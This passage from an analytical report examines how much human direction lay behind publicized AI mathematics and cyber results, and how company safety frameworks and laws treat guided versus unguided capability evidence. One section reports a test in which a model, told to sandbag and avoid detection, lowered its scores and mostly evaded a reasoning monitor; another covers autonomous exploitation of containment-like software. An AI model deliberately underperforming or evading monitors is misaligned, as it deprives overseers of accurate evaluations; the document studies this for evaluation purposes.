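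### What one success can show

A correct proof shows that the model, its scaffold and the people involved were together able to produce it. Open problems also avoid one weakness of benchmarks, because a model can't have memorised a solution that nobody had found. But it may have got part of the solution from published work or from a person.

Readers can't infer a success rate from one success because they don't know how many attempts failed. Suppose one company tries ten problems and has a 50% chance of solving each, while another tries 1,000 and has a 0.5% chance. Each will publish about five proofs, and the two sets may look equally impressive.

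Leaving out failures also understates costs. Last summer, OpenAI published solutions to ten long-standing problems and put the cost of each at under $2,000. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them. If there were 100, the average cost per solution, including failed attempts, would be up to $22,000.

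OpenAI disclosed more in October, when it released 722 papers on 372 problems. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so about 9% led to a published result. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of the 372 were full solutions, so the model fully solved about 6% of the problems it was given. An earlier OpenAI announcement had given a rate of 45%. A company can change this rate a great deal by choosing easier or harder problems, so it means little without the list of problems.

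Most of the October results needed little direction during the run. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most came from a single prompt to a single agent. But OpenAI published the prompts for only ten results, so readers can't check whether the other prompts contained hints.

A list of an AI system's successes can give a very different impression from a systematic test. Google DeepMind's Aletheia, an earlier research system, wrote a mathematics paper independently and disproved a decade-old conjecture. But when its developers ran it on 700 open problems, it got most of them wrong, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's research AI occasionally solves what humans can't*.

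### How much help the companies disclosed

The table lists five results, roughly in order of how much direction people gave.

| Result | What people did during the search | Size of the search |
|---|---|---|
| 3-SAT algorithm (Anthropic) | Nothing, according to Anthropic | 14 million output tokens |
| Bound related to the Riemann hypothesis (Anthropic) | Asked for a second attempt and sent encouragement | 31 million output tokens |
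| Weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms (Anthropic) | Managed the project and wrote simple prompts | About $100,000 for each of two attacks |
| Navier–Stokes (OpenAI) | Assigned versions of the problem, moved agents and passed ideas between groups | About 130 billion output tokens |
| Weaknesses in 1024-bit RSA (Google DeepMind) | Guided the agents as experts | Weeks of research |

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of yes-or-no values can satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three variables. Trying every combination of values for *n* variables takes 2^*n* steps, and the Exponential Time Hypothesis held that every method needs a running time that grows exponentially in *n*. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes this with an algorithm whose running-time exponent becomes an ever smaller fraction of *n* as *n* grows. Anthropic says that an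 internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on 16 October with "no human input", and that its researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. The proof was checked in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. The paper's web page lists human understanding of the text as "some parts".

"No human input" presumably means none after the first prompt, since somebody had to start the run. Anthropic does not say in its statement who chose the problem or what the prompt contained. If the prompt suggested a branch of mathematics, for instance, the run was guided. Anthropic also does not say there how many other runs failed. OpenAI announced its own refutation of the hypothesis on 26 October in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. Two independent successes within weeks make it less likely that either was extraordinary luck.

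Anthropic gave more detail about a smaller result. It says Jarred Sumner, a staff member who is not a mathematician, asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis, which was then unproved. Claude tried 650 ideas, all of which failed. Sumner told it to try again, and about 60 copies of Claude worked for a day and a half. They did not prove the hypothesis, but they found a new lower bound on a related question.

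Sumner's messages were mostly variants of "keep going". They count as elicitation under METR's question, and a scaffold could send them automatically, as Lee and Brumley's scaffold did when an agent stopped early. Still, a tester who had stopped after the first session would have recorded 650 failures and no result.

Claude Mythos Preview found mathematical weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms, rather than in software that uses them. The findings have no immediate effect on systems in use. The Decoder's *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms* reports that Anthropic's researchers mostly managed the project, wrote simple prompts and later verified the results. In one prompt, which Willison quotes, the researchers told the model to ignore easy findings and look for hard ones. The prompt contains no information about any algorithm, but by turning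 down easy findings, the researchers helped decide which results were worth pursuing.

Google DeepMind's agents found two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA, an old version of a widely used encryption method. Digg's *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA* (2026) describes human experts as guiding the agents, but "guiding" doesn't specify who chose the target, who proposed the approach or who checked the results. If the experts only chose the target, a team with less knowledge might have found the same weaknesses. If they proposed the main mathematical idea, the result is evidence of how much agents can help experts, but only weak evidence of what the agents could do alone.

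### How OpenAI directed the Navier–Stokes search

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million, is to determine whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. In versions A and B of the official problem, the flow always stays smooth, while in versions C and D it can break down when a smooth outside force acts on it. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) proves C and D.

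OpenAI's researchers chose the problem. On 1 September they heard rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems, and set a new internal model to work on all the open ones and a few others. They gave versions A and B to some groups of agents and C and D to others. A group that gets C or D knows which answer to aim for, which is an advantage if that answer is right. But OpenAI assigned groups to both answers, much like a scaffold that sends one agent to each part of a program, so nobody had to know in advance which was right.

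OpenAI's later decisions took more judgement. Nearly 100 agents solved an easier problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. OpenAI then judged Navier–Stokes the most promising target, moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems, and gave them the Euler solution. It also used Codex, its coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and share them with the others. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents and had received this kind of guidance. It found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check a version in Lean.

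According to OpenAI, the follow-up prompts drew on the agents' own results. The agents therefore seem to have supplied the mathematics, while people decided which results to share and how to allocate the available computing power. Software could probably make those decisions, but this search doesn't show how well. Quanta Magazine describes the agents as "autonomous" and as working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians, and both descriptions are fair.

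OpenAI also disclosed that its agents used about 300 billion output tokens across all the problems, so more than half went to something other than Navier–Stokes. Readers still can't calculate a success rate, because OpenAI moved agents off the other Millennium problems partway through, without solving them or giving them a full attempt.

The Navier–Stokes search used about 9,000 times as many tokens as Anthropic reported for 3-SAT. That ratio is a poor guide to which problem was harder, because OpenAI's figure covers a whole search with many groups, while Anthropic's may cover only the run that succeeded. OpenAI put the cost of its search at "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), and estimated that a customer would have paid $15 million for a similar effort, according to Live Science.

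### Whether the agents had a hint from rival work

Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working on the same family of problems with Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic but did this research privately. Scientific American traces their method to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had looked for ways to use the outside force to make the equations break down. Buckmaster and Alpöge took up this approach about a year ago with help from language models. On 15 August they proved that the Euler equations can break down under a smooth force.

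Buckmaster says that information about their progress reached OpenAI before it started its own search. Almost nobody else he knew of was trying to reach the prize problem through a smooth force, and he doubts that a model given only the problem statement would arrive at that approach within days. He and Alpöge had also put their drafts into Codex. He says he asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on those sessions and did not get an answer. He does not accuse OpenAI of using the drafts, and says he doesn't know whether it did.

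OpenAI confirms that the rumour behind its search turned out to be about Buckmaster and Alpöge. It denies that its researchers or agents saw any of their work before publication, and says that the proofs differ significantly. It can't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped to improve its models, but considers this unlikely. Smithsonian Magazine reports a firmer statement that Buckmaster's prompts from the previous two months could not have influenced the system. Those two months include the August breakthrough but not the earlier part of the project.

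These possible hints differ in how much they would have helped. The rumour, which OpenAI acknowledges having heard, suggested that a Millennium problem was within reach, much as a planted route guarantees that a cyber range has a solution. The general approach was already public: Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had published it, the agents could read a stored copy of the internet, and versions C and D of the official problem mention an outside force. The choice of approach is therefore weak evidence of a leak. An unpublished draft would have been a much bigger hint, but outsiders can't inspect the training records needed to tell whether one influenced the model.

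The dispute also shows that a short description of human input can be unreliable. Buckmaster says OpenAI first told him that the model had received only the problem statement. During the same call, he says, he learned that a team had worked on the problem, that the model had started with easier ones, and that Codex had written the prompt he was shown. OpenAI's published account also describes the easier problems and the guidance between groups. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* reports that Sébastien Bubeck, one of the OpenAI researchers on the call, disputes a different part of Buckmaster's account, about credit for Alpöge.

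### Easy to check, hard to find

The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that use polynomials to turn one set of numbers into another. At each point, the Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches or shrinks a small region. The conjecture said that if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can always undo the first. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that in July, Alpöge used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample.

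To check a counterexample, a mathematician can calculate the determinant and then confirm that the map sends two different points to the same place. Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, noted that this one is extremely quick to verify and very unlikely to be found by brute force. A rough calculation shows why. A map in three dimensions that uses polynomials of degree up to 5 has 168 coefficients. Even if each could only be −1, 0 or 1, the number of maps to try would be

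3^168 ≈ 10^80

Finding a result is harder than checking it, just as searching a whole program for a flaw is harder than recognising the flaw in an isolated function. A quick check lets a model test its own ideas and lets anyone confirm the result without trusting Anthropic. But the check doesn't show whether the model worked from a bare prompt or from weeks of suggestions by Alpöge, a professional mathematician. Lean can likewise confirm that a proof is correct, but it can't identify who thought of it.

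Mathematical results may also make AI systems look more capable than they are in other fields, because correct answers in mathematics are easy to confirm. A system that can automatically discard thousands of wrong proofs may do much worse in a laboratory, where each check can take days. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed, criticises the use of specific mathematical tasks to measure the general reasoning ability of commercial products.

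### What a report would have to disclose

*Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), from an advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study, asks AI companies to publish the model's name, the prompts, a summary of its reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost. It also asks them to explain how they came to use AI on each problem. For a large release, it asks how they chose the problems and how many of similar difficulty the model failed to solve. OpenAI says in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it drew on this advice for its October release. The company published computing estimates and the number of problems attempted, but only ten summaries of the model's reasoning.

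The advisory group mainly wants mathematicians to be able to understand and build on the results. Evidence of unguided ability requires some further details:

- every message that people sent during the search, and every decision to stop, restart or move agents
- the number of separate runs on the same problem, including failed ones
- the papers, websites and earlier results that the agents could read
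- what the staff knew about other people's progress when they chose the problem and wrote the prompts
- whether the training data included unpublished work on the problem

Outsiders also need a way to check these details. In First Proof, mathematicians gave AI systems ten research problems that the people who wrote them had already solved. In the pilot round in February, Google and OpenAI at least partly solved eight, while public entries solved three. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* lists better unreleased models, better scaffolds and undisclosed human help as possible reasons for the gap. Google said its method involved "absolutely no human intervention", and the organisers designed stricter rules for the second round to verify such claims.

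A company could also repeat its own discovery. This would be expensive for Navier–Stokes but probably cheap for 3-SAT. Leech and colleagues very roughly equate 1 to 20 million tokens with $100 to $1,000, so 20 runs of 14 million tokens might cost less than $20,000. Anthropic would have to use the same model version and prompt, and block internet access because the solution is now online. The share of successful runs would estimate the success rate, and even zero out of 20 would suggest a rate below about 14%. If the original prompt contained more than the problem, another 20 runs without the extra information would show how much it had helped.

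## What safety frameworks and laws say about helped and unhelped results

A safety framework is a company's published policy on which AI capabilities it considers dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. The wording of each capability threshold determines which test results count towards it. If a threshold describes what a model can do alone, a success that depended on an expert's hint is weak evidence that the model has reached it. If the threshold describes how much a model helps people, the same success may be the kind of evidence the company should look for.

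### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, and sets two levels for each, High and Critical. A High model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Critical model creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model, and also during development for a Critical model.

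In cybersecurity, a model is High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It could do this by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find and exploit zero-days (flaws that the software's maintainers don't yet know about) of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention".
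- It can devise and carry out novel attacks, end to end, against hardened targets "given only a high level desired goal".

Both levels involve automation, but only Critical limits the help an agent can receive. If an analyst picks out one part of a program and an agent finds and exploits a flaw there, the result could count towards High because the agent automated much of the work. It is doubtful evidence for Critical, though, because the analyst did part of the search.

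The two Critical conditions also limit different kinds of help. "Without human intervention" most naturally refers to what people do during the run, so testers could still name the target beforehand. "Given only a high level desired goal" also limits what the agent is told at the start. If testers name a document reader as the target and then leave the agent alone for a week, a success would fit the first condition but arguably not the second. If they also supply a list of steps, a success would fit neither condition very well.

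Neither condition rules out a scaffold, and the framework's wording of the first condition refers to a "tool-augmented model". The definition doesn't settle the hard case of a scaffold with expert knowledge in its prompts, like AISLE's scanner for memory errors. The experts do nothing during the run, but their knowledge has already influenced where the model looks.

OpenAI has also explained the levels in plainer words, which don't quite match the definitions. In a post about cyber resilience, OpenAI described High models as ones that can develop working zero-day exploits against "well-defended systems", or "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions. The second condition is about uplift, which the framework's definition of High doesn't mention. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a Critical model as one that can find and exploit unknown flaws across "many well-protected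 systems without a person guiding each step". In these explanations, Critical differs from High mainly in the word "many" and the lack of guidance. The explanation of Critical is also looser than the definition, since a person who guided every third step would be intervening without guiding each step.

The other two fields mix uplift and autonomy as well.

| Field | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
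| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help to create known threats | Enables an expert to develop a dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process with connected equipment and no human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to scaling attacks, for example by automating them | Exploits unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human intervention, or carries out novel attacks from a high-level goal |
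| AI self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research |

OpenAI's High level in biology is the clearest uplift threshold. The company measures how much a model helps compared with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, so a model can count as High even if it helps little more than last year's models did.

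### How OpenAI says it will elicit capabilities

OpenAI aims to find out how much capability the attackers in its threat model could get from an AI model. It therefore commits to testing the model at its most capable settings, using a version that almost never refuses and "the best presently-available scaffolds". If OpenAI plans to publish the model's weights, the tests should include further training.

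These rules treat a good scaffold as part of what the model can do, and any single round of testing as a lower bound, because scaffolds keep improving. OpenAI commits to reassessing its tests as scaffolds improve. A new scaffold can also require a new assessment, since the framework covers agentic systems that substantially extend what OpenAI's models can do. But the framework sets no fixed safety margin, such as a number of points below a threshold at which OpenAI would act.

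For each automated test, OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold", a score that suggests the model may have reached the capability level being tested. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders, weighs the scores with other evidence and can ask for deeper studies, such as laboratory trials, before making a recommendation to the company's leadership. A high score with hints therefore doesn't automatically trigger any action, and the group has to judge how much of the score to credit to the model rather than the hints.

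Unguided results are also relevant to the risk from a misaligned model, one that causes harm on its own. OpenAI's framework treats this risk separately from that of a malicious user. One argument it accepts for the safety of a possibly misaligned model is that the model can't carry out harmful tasks autonomously. An unguided success weakens that argument a lot, but a success with an expert's hint weakens it only a little. A model's inability to act autonomously doesn't protect against a malicious expert, who can supply the hint.

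A model could also undermine the tests by sandbagging, or doing worse on purpose. The framework calls for elicitation that overcomes this, or for a conservative upper bound on the score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for that model, shows how hard the first option has become. When OpenAI told Astra to sandbag on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught less than 11% of the sandbagged answers, compared with nearly all of those from the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was following instructions, so this is not evidence that it sandbagged in its real evaluations. But OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that tried to sandbag.

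### The first Critical rating

In 2025, OpenAI had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before it had one. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, which was still in development. OpenAI had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High in cybersecurity. Eleven days later, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising the framework.

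OpenAI concluded on 1 September that Astra met the Critical threshold, and released it two days later as GPT-6 Astra. *Path to Astra* and the system card still used the two conditions from 2025. Both documents left out "tool-augmented", but this probably changes nothing, because their summaries say Astra has the ability "with the right tools and access".

OpenAI tightened its controls in August because it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It concluded that Astra had done so more than three weeks after tightening them, so in practice the early move worked as a safety margin. The framework's rule was stricter in one respect, since it called for a halt to further development until OpenAI had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. OpenAI says it paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident and held back a large training run until 28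 August, but continued smaller work under stricter controls.

### Which evidence supported the rating

The tests behind the rating gave Astra very different amounts of help.

| Test | What Astra received | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | A description of each flaw and the developers' repair | 100% |
| ExploitGym | A description of each flaw and an input that triggers it | Better than GPT-5.6 Sol |
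| Sandbox Bench | The source code of a named program | 10 of 22 targets, against 1 for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Expert-supervised runs | A goal, a named target, its source code and standard tools | Working attacks on a browser and an operating system |
| FrontierCyber, run by Irregular | Real software or hardware to attack | 86 of 226 challenges, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| CyScenarioBench, run by Irregular | A long attack task | 9 of 10 challenges solved at least once |

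The first two tests can't show that a model meets either Critical condition, because the testers supply the flaw. A perfect score on ExploitBench is also less impressive than it looks, because OpenAI suspects that Astra memorized some published flaws during training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used a different published flaw that it recalled.

OpenAI therefore built a second version of the test from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this version, and also found and used two zero-days that nobody had asked it to look for. As with the unintended flaws in the original ExploitGym study, a test that began with known flaws produced some evidence of unguided discovery.

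Sandbox Bench comes closer to the definition. Its 22 targets resemble software that OpenAI uses to contain its models, and all but one of the flaws were zero-days. Testers told Astra which program to target but not what the flaw was. Astra's ten successes are good evidence that it can find such flaws by itself. However, OpenAI says these programs are only one layer of its defences, so they may be easier targets than the "hardened" systems in the definition.

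### What "expert-led" meant

The strongest evidence comes from what OpenAI calls "expert-led assessments". OpenAI's experts supervised the runs for safety and checked the results. Despite the name, OpenAI did not allow them to share any knowledge or ideas with the model, Astra, or to influence the direction of its research.

OpenAI contrasts this with how researchers normally work with agents, where the researcher suggests ideas, points the agent at a familiar part of the program, and stops it from following dead ends. Astra had a named target and the source code, but wasn't told where to look or what kind of flaw to expect. It ran in OpenAI's standard Codex scaffold, with web access and up to 64 helper agents.

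In the operating system test, Astra found several unknown flaws and used one to gain full control from an ordinary user account, all within 12 hours. In the browser test, Astra produced a working attack after 29 hours, but the experts then discovered that the test version lacked some of the public version's protections. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the public version, which took another 12 hours.

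That request was a human intervention under a literal reading of the definition. But it contained no hint about a flaw, so it would count as elicitation under METR's question. The testers might not have needed to ask if they had supplied the right version at the start. The operating system result doesn't have this problem, so it is better evidence that the "without human intervention" condition was met.

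OpenAI described these runs as a test of whether Astra could autonomously develop zero-day exploits "against real hardened targets", which is close to the wording of the first Critical condition. Its public summary of the rating also paraphrases that condition. The rating therefore seems to rest mainly on the first condition, and a model needs to meet only one of the conditions.

The evidence that Astra can work autonomously is stronger than the evidence that it can succeed against "many" systems. OpenAI describes two successes in detail but does not say how many other targets or runs failed, so the success rate is unknown. Irregular's FrontierCyber challenges, which use real systems, provide some evidence of breadth. According to the system card, Astra's successes there included zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges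 and did not succeed against the targets Irregular calls "fully hardened".

How much this matters depends on what "hardened" means in the definition. OpenAI's browser and operating system would count as hardened under most readings, but the evidence is mixed under Irregular's stricter reading. Given the stakes, OpenAI's choice to rate Astra as Critical seems reasonable, since a mistaken rating would mostly mean extra safeguards, which can be relaxed.

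The evidence for the second condition was less direct in September. On CyScenarioBench, which tests long attacks, Astra's average success rate was 59%, 32 points above GPT-5.6 Sol's. This shows that the model can often put many steps together, but not that its strategies were novel or that it was given only a high-level goal.

### What outside testers added for GPT-6.2 Astra

GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the tests that inform the company's assessment of the Critical level from "additional informational assessments". This usefully distinguishes evidence about the threshold from general measures of progress.

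Two weeks later, AISI published its Zero Energy results, the closest thing so far to a test of the second condition. The models were given only an objective, and the network had been reviewed and had no planted route, so it comes close to "hardened" and "novel". Both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded, and GPT-6 Astra's success supports OpenAI's September rating after the fact.

The results only partly match the definition, which requires an end-to-end attack on a hardened target. The models had a head start and no defenders to evade, so a strict reader could accept that GPT-6.2 Astra devised its own strategy from a high-level goal but doubt that it met the other requirements.

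SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) reports mixed changes in biological capability from earlier models, with no distinct jump. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested several versions of the same model, including an unreleased one without biological safeguards. That version fits OpenAI's rule about testing with almost no refusals. Tests of the versions with safeguards measured how much of the capability an ordinary user could reach. An early version with only its outer filters switched off rarely refused one set of dangerous requests. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an update that refused all of them. Every version with the full production safeguards had refused these requests throughout.

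SecureBio delivered its first findings four days after receiving access and its final report two weeks later. An attacker could spend much longer on elicitation, which is another reason to treat the capability results as a lower bound.

### Uplift thresholds and tests without people

OpenAI's High threshold for biology is about helping novices, but none of the four main tests in the GPT-6 Astra card involves novices. The tests compare the model's answers to questions about laboratory work with experts' answers. Astra exceeded the indicative threshold on three of the four, so as a precaution OpenAI treated it as High. OpenAI says laboratory uplift studies might eventually change this conclusion, and the novice trial described earlier suggests that they could.

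On one of these tests, whether Astra reached the threshold also depended on how refusals were scored. The test has 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge, with an indicative threshold of 80%, or 48 correct answers. Astra scored 63.33%, equivalent to 38 correct answers. When OpenAI counted every refusal and evasive answer as correct, the score rose to 90%, or 54 correct answers.

Counting refusals as correct answers gives an upper bound, because the model would surely have got some of the refused questions wrong. This makes sense as a safety margin, but it can make a model look more capable because it refuses more often. OpenAI attributes the very large jumps in some of its biology scores mostly to safety training that increased refusals. For the Critical level, OpenAI also tested a version that doesn't refuse, which gives a more accurate figure. Astra was below the indicative threshold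 on all four of the newer Critical tests.

The same mismatch exists in AI self-improvement. The High threshold compares a model to an assistant for every researcher, while one of the main tests has the model debug 41 past experiments by itself. Astra solved 78%, below the indicative threshold. A model could solve fewer experiments on its own and still save researchers a lot of time, or solve more and save them little if its work is slow to check.

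### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Other companies differ in which risks they assess by uplift and which by autonomy. In the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the weapons threshold was based on uplift and would be met if a model could significantly help people with a basic technical background. The first threshold for AI research was based on autonomy and would be met if a model could fully automate the work of a junior remote researcher at the company. The policy set no formal threshold for cyberattacks, although Anthropic committed to studying the risk. Anthropic has since revised the policy.

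The 2025 version required testers to assume that attackers might steal a model or bypass its safeguards. Testers therefore had to include models without safety training and consider the scaffolds, further training and expert prompting that a realistic attacker could use. Part of the safety margin came from the timing of tests. Anthropic had to repeat its full assessment after a large increase in training compute or six months of accumulated improvements in elicitation, and testers had to forecast how much scores might rise before the next round.

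In the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, a model reached the cyber threshold if it provided enough uplift in high-impact attacks to cause severe additional harm. That version had no separate threshold for autonomous cyberattacks, so an unguided success mattered only as evidence of how much harm attackers could do with the model. The framework did cover autonomy in AI research, with a level for automating the work of whole research teams. Google DeepMind aimed to give models suitable scaffolds when eliciting their capabilities. As a safety margin, it used an "alert threshold", a score that a model would reach before the dangerous level, giving the company warning.

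The same result could therefore have had different consequences at the three companies. If a model took over a hardened network on its own, but experts with the model did no better than experts without it, OpenAI's definition would point towards Critical. Google DeepMind's 2025 wording would have required an extra step, which was to judge whether the attack added to the expected harm. The attack probably would have, because software can run many attacks at once and experts are scarce.

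### Rules in Europe and the United States

Governments increasingly rely on these company frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, explain that developers can show they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing its Code of Practice, which requires them to give regulators a framework that meets certain criteria. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and sets fines of up to $1 million each time they violate it. It remains unclear what counts as a violation, and vague wording about elicitation makes violations harder to establish.

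The EU's Code, published in July 2025, has the most explicit elicitation duty of the rules discussed here. Developers that sign its safety chapter must use state-of-the-art methods that minimise the risk of understating a model's capabilities, including suitable scaffolds, tools, computing budgets and further training. At a minimum, their elicitation must match what the relevant misusers could realistically do and how people are likely to use the model, for example with similar scaffolds and tools. When developers set risk levels, they must leave a safety margin for under-elicitation and later improvements in capability.

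The amount of elicitation needed to match a realistic misuser depends on who that misuser is. A company worried about a lone novice might test with a popular scaffold and simple prompts. A company worried about a well-funded criminal group would need a custom scaffold and a large budget, and might also need guided runs, because such a group could hire someone who knows the target. The duty to use state-of-the-art methods prevents a company from assuming a weak attacker to justify less rigorous testing.

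How a company describes a risk can affect how it tests for it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is separate from its *Preparedness Framework* and refers to the European Commission's guidance, includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" in its description of cyber risk. This is a form of uplift, and unguided runs alone can't rule it out. The two Critical conditions in the *Preparedness Framework* don't include it.

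Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, reports that the White House completed a voluntary cyber testing scheme by the deadline set in an executive order of 2 June. Stanciuc describes its purpose in two ways, as testing whether models "can be used to hack" and whether AI "can carry out cyberattacks". The first would call for trials with people or guided runs, and the second for unguided runs. Companies can decline to take part, so the scheme can't impose an elicitation duty on those that decline.

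### How much the frameworks commit companies to

Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the non-profit SaferAI, compared 12 companies' frameworks with standards from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria and published the quotes and reasoning behind each of the 780 scores. Overall scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%.

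The assessment compares how companies set risk thresholds and monitor models against them, including whether they justify their elicitation against what threat actors could do. The median score was 17% for risk analysis, which includes setting thresholds, and 21% for risk treatment, which includes monitoring results against them. These scores combine many criteria, so a low score doesn't prove that a company neglected elicitation.

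The standard behind the scores does address scaffolds that improve after release. Stelling and colleagues argue that thresholds need safety margins because dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, and that companies may have to update their safeguards when scaffolds improve, even if the model stays the same. They also found that better commitments are possible now, since a company that adopted the best practice among the 12 on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

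Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores may partly reflect how new the field is. They also scored only whether a commitment was present, not how good it was or whether the company kept it. For example, OpenAI promises to test with the best available scaffolds, and it used its standard Codex scaffold for Astra's expert-supervised runs, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a better one existed. This hardly matters for Astra, which reached the highest level anyway, but a better scaffold might have changed the rating of a model like GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI rated High.

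## How thresholds should treat helped results: the arguments

Companies could apply a capability threshold in at least four ways. They could count the best result a realistic misuser could get with any available help, or only the results of unguided end-to-end runs. They could count only the improvement over older models that had the same help. Or they could set the threshold for the whole system, including the scaffold. The same test results can cross the threshold under one of these rules but not under another.

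### One model under four rules

Suppose a company requires extra safeguards for any model that can find and exploit a flaw in a well-protected program in at least 25% of runs. Its new model succeeds in 2% of unguided runs in the testers' own simple scaffold, and in 60% when the testers tell it which part of the program to search. A scaffold that anyone can download raises the unguided rate to 35%. The company's previous model reaches 33% in that scaffold.

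| Rule | What the company compares with 25 | Extra safeguards? |
|---|---|---|
| Best result for a realistic misuser, plus a margin | 35%, or 60% if the misuser knows where to look | Yes |
| Unguided runs, simple scaffold only | 2% | No |
| Unguided runs, any scaffold | 35% | Yes |
| Increase over the previous model with the same help | 2 points | No |
| Whole system | 35% with the new model, 33% with the old one | Yes, for both models |

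The unguided rule takes up two rows of the table because people disagree about whether a scaffold counts as help. The public scaffold contains no information about the target program, so runs in it are also unguided. A tester who tried only the simple scaffold would report 2% and could conclude in good faith that the model was far below the threshold.

### Counting the best result a misuser could get

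OpenAI's commitment to test with the best available scaffolds and the EU Code's duty to match what relevant misusers could do both follow the realistic-misuser rule. The argument for this rule is that misusers choose their own help, so a test with less help than they could easily get can understate what they could do.

The rule doesn't require testers to find the most a model could ever do. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, say that this maximum is increasingly elusive because scaffolds and large computing budgets are expensive to explore. They describe developers as moving to the narrower question of what someone with given resources could get out of the model in a given time.

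A company that sets a threshold for what someone can do "with realistic help" has to say who that person is. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) finds that company thresholds often don't specify whether a novice or an expert is using the model, and warns that tests without experts may understate the risk. In the invented case, a novice with the public scaffold gets 35%, and an expert who knows the program gets at least 60%. Both results are above the 25% threshold, but if it were 50%, only the expert's would be. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends making thresholds specific enough that different evaluators with the same resources would reach the same conclusion. "With realistic help" is too vague for that unless the company also specifies the misuser's skills, budget and time.

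A margin between test results and thresholds allows for help that doesn't exist yet. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that companies leave different margins. OpenAI has instead acted when it could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* notes that some tests can help rule out a capability but can't establish that a model has it. Tests with generous hints often work this way. If a model fails even when testers tell it where a flaw is, it will probably fail without the hint, but if it succeeds, testers still don't know how often it would succeed unaided.

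Critics can object that enough help would push almost any model over the threshold. Someone who already knows where a flaw is has done much of the work, so the company would be restricting the model because of that person's skill. Unnecessary restrictions also have drawbacks. Constantin reports that the monitoring OpenAI introduced in August adds about 20% in computing overhead, and OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to interrupt some legitimate security work.

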